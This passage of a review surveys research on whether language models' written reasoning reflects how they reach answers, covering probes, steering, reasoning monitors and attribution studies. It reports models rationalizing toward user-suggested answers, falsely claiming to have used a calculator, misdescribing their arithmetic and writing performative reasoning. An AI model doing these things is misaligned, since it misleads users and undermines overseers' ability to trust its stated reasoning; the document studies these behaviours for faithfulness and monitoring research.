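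When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane replaced the activations for a name in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning, the model changed its answer in 76.9% of cases. When they changed the name in the text instead, it did so in 88.2%, and the gap was widest on the easiest problems. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model depends on its steps. Part of the gap may arise because replacing activations is a weaker intervention, since even replacing those for the original fact in the question changed the answer only 83% of the time.

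The results from their smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seem to contradict Jia and Mu. The share of answers that followed the substituted step fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones, which suggests the model relied less on its written reasoning as the problems got harder. But a weak model may follow the substituted step and then make a mistake in a later one, and the test counts such an answer as not following the substituted step.

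### The steps that readers pick out

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's chain of thought influence later ones. Each question marked one sentence in the reasoning and four earlier ones, and asked which of the four would change the marked sentence if it were deleted. The 80 participants answered correctly 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

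This test is hard and has little to do with the model's answer. In one example, the marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters", and the sentence that mattered was a remark about breaking the problem down step by step. Without that remark, the model wrote a different sentence next. A reader could miss that effect and still know which facts the solution needs.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure importance by the effect on the final answer:

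importance of a step = P(same final answer, continuing after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

The researchers estimated each probability by having the model continue about 50 times. In one geometry solution, the model twice suspected a mistake and decided to check. The first of these steps had no effect. The second uncovered a wrong sign in the position of a point and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

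When Qwen3-1.7B worked on a set of maths problems with its long-reasoning mode off, only 1.8% of the steps it wrote clearly moved the probability by more than 10 percentage points. Its reasoning was more likely to include at least one such step on harder problems, which agrees with Jia and Mu.

The readers in this study were language models, not people. The best reader without special training did better than chance at finding the important steps, but its score was only about a ninth of the maximum the measurements allowed. Training helped mainly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. In wrong solutions, 55% to 60% of the steps that the stronger trained readers ranked in the top 0.5% for importance were actually important, compared with 8% to 16% in correct solutions. Wrong solutions may be easier partly because the important step is often the one that states the answer.

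Du and colleagues also found that, from the first step, larger models were likely to reach the correct answer on more problems than smaller models were. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins. But each continuation included the rest of the reasoning, so the result shows that the model would reliably reach the answer, not that it could have answered immediately.

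For the same reason, a step can score zero and still be needed. If the model would multiply 0.24 by 0.3 in every continuation of the television problem, writing the multiplication down doesn't raise its chance of reaching 7.2%, though the model might fail if something stopped it from multiplying. Step 1 would also score zero only because it repeats the question, even though the conclusion depends on the fact it states.

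## Language models whose internal activity is read

Editing a model's written reasoning shows whether its answer depends on that text, but not whether the model had an answer before it started writing. To find that out, researchers look for signs of its eventual answer in the model's activations.

### How a probe is trained

A language model processes each small piece of text, called a token, in a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations, which a probe reads.

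*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* describes probes for five small models, two from Gemma 2 and three from Qwen 2.5. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement fits a description, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the colon, before the model wrote its reasoning and answer.

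Using 500 questions, the researchers averaged the activations that had come before a "yes" and those that had come before a "no", and subtracted one average from the other:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction from "no" to "yes". The researchers then scored 500 new questions by how closely each one's activations lined up with w. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

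| Model | Task | Correct without reasoning | Correct with reasoning | AUC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| | Social rules | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| | Sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| | Logic | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Anachronisms | 73.1% | 77.2% | 0.997 |
| | Social rules | 78.6% | 81.2% | 0.996 |
| | Sport | 67.2% | 76.4% | 0.924 |
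| | Logic | 62.4% | 62.2% | 0.688 |

The probes generally did best on tasks where reasoning helped least, as one would expect if the model already had an answer. On logic, however, reasoning did not help the smaller Gemma model at all, yet the probe did badly. The model may have been close to guessing, which would leave little for a probe to find. A probe's poor performance is therefore not good evidence that the written reasoning produced the answer.

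### Present in the activations, but perhaps not used

A probe can find information in a model's internal activity that plays no part in the model's answer. Similarly, a listener may be able to tell from a lecturer's accent where she grew up, though the accent doesn't affect her conclusions.

A probe may also work out the answer itself. One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. The model's activations will reflect both the battle and the phone. A probe could learn that old battles and modern gadgets tend to go with "yes", even if the model had not yet combined the two.

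A model's early answer can also change later. When the researchers replaced the models' reasoning with dots, at most 20% of correct answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, so the models usually did not need the reasoning. But when the researchers substituted reasoning that contained a mistake, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their correct answers about anachronisms, a task on which the probes had predicted the answers almost perfectly.

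### Steering a model to the wrong answer

To test whether a model uses what a probe finds, researchers can change the activations. This is called steering. The researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and, at every token it wrote, pushed its activations toward the opposite answer:

new activations = old activations + αw

The number α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α pushes toward "no". If the model uses this direction, the push should change its answer.

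A strong enough push in any direction might also make the model answer at random, which would change about half its answers to yes-or-no questions. The researchers repeated the test with pushes of the same length in random directions at right angles to w. Pushing along w changed more answers in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which random pushes affected less.

Some steered models wrote reasons to match the new answer. In one example, a model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When the researchers steered it toward "plausible", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and accepted the sentence. The paper calls this confabulation, but the false claim is about Messi, not about why the model chose its answer.

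Other steered models wrote true premises but drew the wrong conclusion. One repeated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

Another language model sorted the steered responses, all of which ended in a wrong answer. In a random sample of 200, it found 47 like the Messi example and 40 like the limes. In another 108, a premise was false and the conclusion didn't follow. The sorting model mistakenly called the other five sound. More than half of the sample was plainly bad reasoning, which became more common as the steering got stronger. Some of the changed answers probably came from general damage to the steered model's reasoning.

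The two clearer patterns suggest different causes for the model's answers. The false claim about Messi may have led the model to its answer, in which case steering worked through the written reasoning. The premise about limes can't have led to the rejection. But the researchers were still steering the model when it wrote its last sentence, so they may simply have made the word "implausible" more likely. They acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer.

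The direction w also seems to represent something more general than an answer. When the researchers translated it into words, they got "impossible" for anachronisms in some models, and "unacceptable" and "inappropriate" for social rules. The experiment therefore shows that an idea relevant to the answer is present before the reasoning and can affect the answer, but not that the model had already decided.

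The probes did considerably worse on GPT-OSS 20B, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length, except on the anachronisms task, where the AUC was still above 0.9. Steering hardly changed the model's answers even on that task. Either the model did not rely on the information that the probe found, or this way of steering doesn't work on it.

### Easy questions and hard ones

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It tested them on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the MMLU exam questions, which mainly require recall, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve.

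They tried to predict each final answer from only part of the reasoning, in three ways. A probe predicted it from the model's activations. In forced answering, they cut the reasoning short and made the model choose an option at once. Another language model, the monitor, read the text so far and identified which option the reasoning was leaning toward, if any. If the first two methods find the answer long before the monitor does, the model is leaning toward an answer that its text does not yet show.

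A probe that read one token at a time was right only 32% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's exam answers, where guessing gives 25%. A probe that combined many tokens averaged 88% over the course of the reasoning. To check that this probe was not solving the questions itself, the researchers trained another on random labels, and it scored 28%. That check is weak, because random labels contain nothing to learn. Forced answering is better evidence that the answer comes from the model, because the model states it directly.

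On the exam questions, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On the science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues summarized this as the gap between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the monitor's did, with zero meaning the same rate.

| Model | Gap on exam questions | Gap on science questions |
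|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The gap almost vanished on the harder questions for DeepSeek-R1 but fell by only about half for GPT-OSS 120B. The researchers had trained the probes on exam questions, and the probes were less accurate on the science questions, so they may have missed some early answers. But forced answering, which needs no training, gave similar gaps.

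On one exam question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. There is no evidence in the probe's readings that anything in this text could have changed the model's answer, whereas the neurologist's examination could have changed her diagnosis.

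They also counted how often a model corrected itself, had a sudden realization or reconsidered. If models wrote things like "wait" merely for show, these moments should be as common when the answer was settled as when it wasn't. DeepSeek-R1 had about 20 of them per thousand steps in responses where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and about 45 per thousand in other responses. The rates for GPT-OSS 120B were 53 and 96.

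These moments are therefore a sign of real uncertainty, though the paper's summary overstates how often they occur alongside large shifts in belief with the phrase "almost exclusively". Their timing is also hard to interpret. On the exam questions, but not the science questions, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider within ten steps of a large shift in the probe's reading as at other times. In GPT-OSS 120B, the written change of mind tended to come before the internal one. The results also depended substantially on the size of shift and number of steps the researchers chose.

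### How often reasoning overturns an early answer

A model can initially favour one answer and then reach another by reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 did this on a question about the output of some Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At the 38th step, the model identified the version as Python 3. Both its text and the probe's prediction then changed to a different answer.

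How often this happens depends on the task. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) studies a 32-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. On 67% of questions, the model's immediate answer matched the one it usually gave after reasoning. Reasoning mostly increased the probability of the answer that was already most probable.

When a language model has the right answer early in a math problem, it usually keeps it. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports 2,936 attempts by a small model at 367 problems. The model had the correct answer early and finished with a wrong one in only 3.4% of the attempts.

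Wrong early answers can be much less stable. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) tests a rule that stops a model as soon as its forced answers begin to agree with each other. Across 684 runs, applying the rule as early as possible gave the right answer 27.5% of the time, compared with 85.2% when the reasoning ran to the end. Further reasoning must therefore have replaced a wrong answer with a right one in at least 57.7% of runs.

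The same experiments cast doubt on forced answering as a measure of what a model has decided. The researchers asked for an answer in two different wordings at the same point in the reasoning. Early on, the answer often depended on the wording, so a model that answers when forced to may not have settled on that answer before it was asked.

Some early mistakes do persist. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) asked an open-weight model a question for which the right advice was to drive rather than walk. The model got it wrong in 194 of 210 attempts. Letting it think at length before answering raised its success rate by only about five percentage points.

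Garcia stopped a model after each step of its reasoning and found almost no early commitment to an answer. After the first step, the model could answer fewer than 5% of the problems it would eventually get right, and its accuracy rose gradually from there.

Training matters as well as the task. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) tracks a model's confidence in its final answer at each step of its reasoning. Confidence barely changed in ordinary chat models but clearly rose in models trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. In one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, confidence shifted markedly even when the final answer was the same as the initial one. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't rule out that the reasoning could have changed it.

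### Predicting whether a model will follow a hint

In these experiments, researchers looked for an answer without knowing what had led the model to it. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) supplied a cause by planting hints in multiple-choice questions. They tested Qwen-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of questions, hinting at each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already filled in for the model, or a label in the question's formatting.

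Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict, before the model wrote any reasoning, whether it would switch to the hinted option. When the hint was the expert's opinion or the label, they excluded responses containing words such as "hint" or "expert". The AUC averaged between 0.65 and 0.82, depending on the model, the questions and the kind of hint.

They then looked only at cases where the model chose the hinted option, and tried to tell whether it would have chosen that option without the hint. A probe using activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as GPT-5-nano, a small language model that read the whole response. A probe using activations from the end of the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, though only slightly in Llama's case. A stronger language model reading the same responses might have done as well as the second probe.

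The early probes may have been measuring uncertainty rather than a decision to follow the hint, since models are probably more likely to follow a hint when they are unsure of the answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not steer the models, and they leave open whether the features their probes rely on affect the answer.

They also trained probes to read which option the hint had favoured. When Qwen answered exam questions with an expert's opinion as the hint, the probe was right 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning, little better than chance in the middle, and 95% of the time near the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. But the drop in the middle doesn't show that the model had lost the hint, because it can attend to the prompt at any time.

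At the end of the reasoning, these probes could usually identify the hinted option even when the model had rejected it. Finding the hint in the activations therefore can't show that it produced the answer.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of their models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers. They approximated the model's computation with units called features, each responding to something recognizable, such as a number that ends in 9. They then worked out which features influenced which others.

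When the model added 36 and 59, it used two routes at once. One estimated the sum as somewhere near 92. The other used the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gave 95.

When asked how it got the answer, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, and it is a good reason to believe the answer is 95. The explanation is partly accurate, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But it leaves out the estimate, and the researchers found no carrying.

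The researchers think the model misdescribes how it does sums because it learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do them through a separate process. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of how people explain themselves.

The researchers also checked that the model uses the feature for 6 and 9. The same feature was active when the model correctly predicted 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of a journal. When they replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

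### Working backward from a suggested answer

In another experiment, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5. It can't calculate that cosine, at least not directly. The user said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which gives 4 when multiplied by 5.

The features show that the model got 0.8 by dividing the suggested answer, 4, by 5, the number it was about to multiply by. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8. When they changed the suggested answer, the model wrote different reasoning that led to the new one. In this case the conclusion produced the reason, although the text presented the reason first.

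On an easier problem, which needed the square root of 0.64, the model calculated the root properly. It reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself on the way. When the user suggested no answer for the difficult cosine, the model still gave a value and wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that it was probably guessing.

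These cases identify the cause of a written step more precisely than a probe can. They show that a model can work backward from an answer, but not how often models do, because the cases are few and the researchers chose examples where their method worked. The researchers also could not explain why the model turned to the user's suggestion.

### Words that a larger model doesn't write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also from Anthropic, describes the Jacobian lens, a method for reading the activations of a newer and larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The method estimates how much the activations at one point in a text raise the chance that the model will produce each word, either then or later. It averages this effect over a thousand other texts. The highest-ranked words are ones the model is ready to produce, whether or not it ever does.

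When the model counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the reply. When the researchers suppressed what the lens reads, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex reasoning, which is evidence that it uses this information. In its basic form, the lens finds only words that consist of a single token.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, used the lens to follow two smaller models through their whole chain of thought, and trained a classifier to recognize unfaithful reasoning. Its balanced accuracy averaged about 74% over five sets of examples, compared with 50% for guessing. For both models, this was at least nine points better than probes that read a single moment. On a set of hard biology questions, its balanced accuracy with Qwen3 was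 only about 60%, so even a method that follows the whole chain of thought misses much of the unfaithful reasoning.

The lens also led to an experiment on whether the reasons a model would give can affect what it does. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better when nobody interrupted it, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. After the training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens during these uninterrupted runs, and most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed them from the activations. Cushman proposed that people can similarly come to act on reasons they first gave only to explain themselves.
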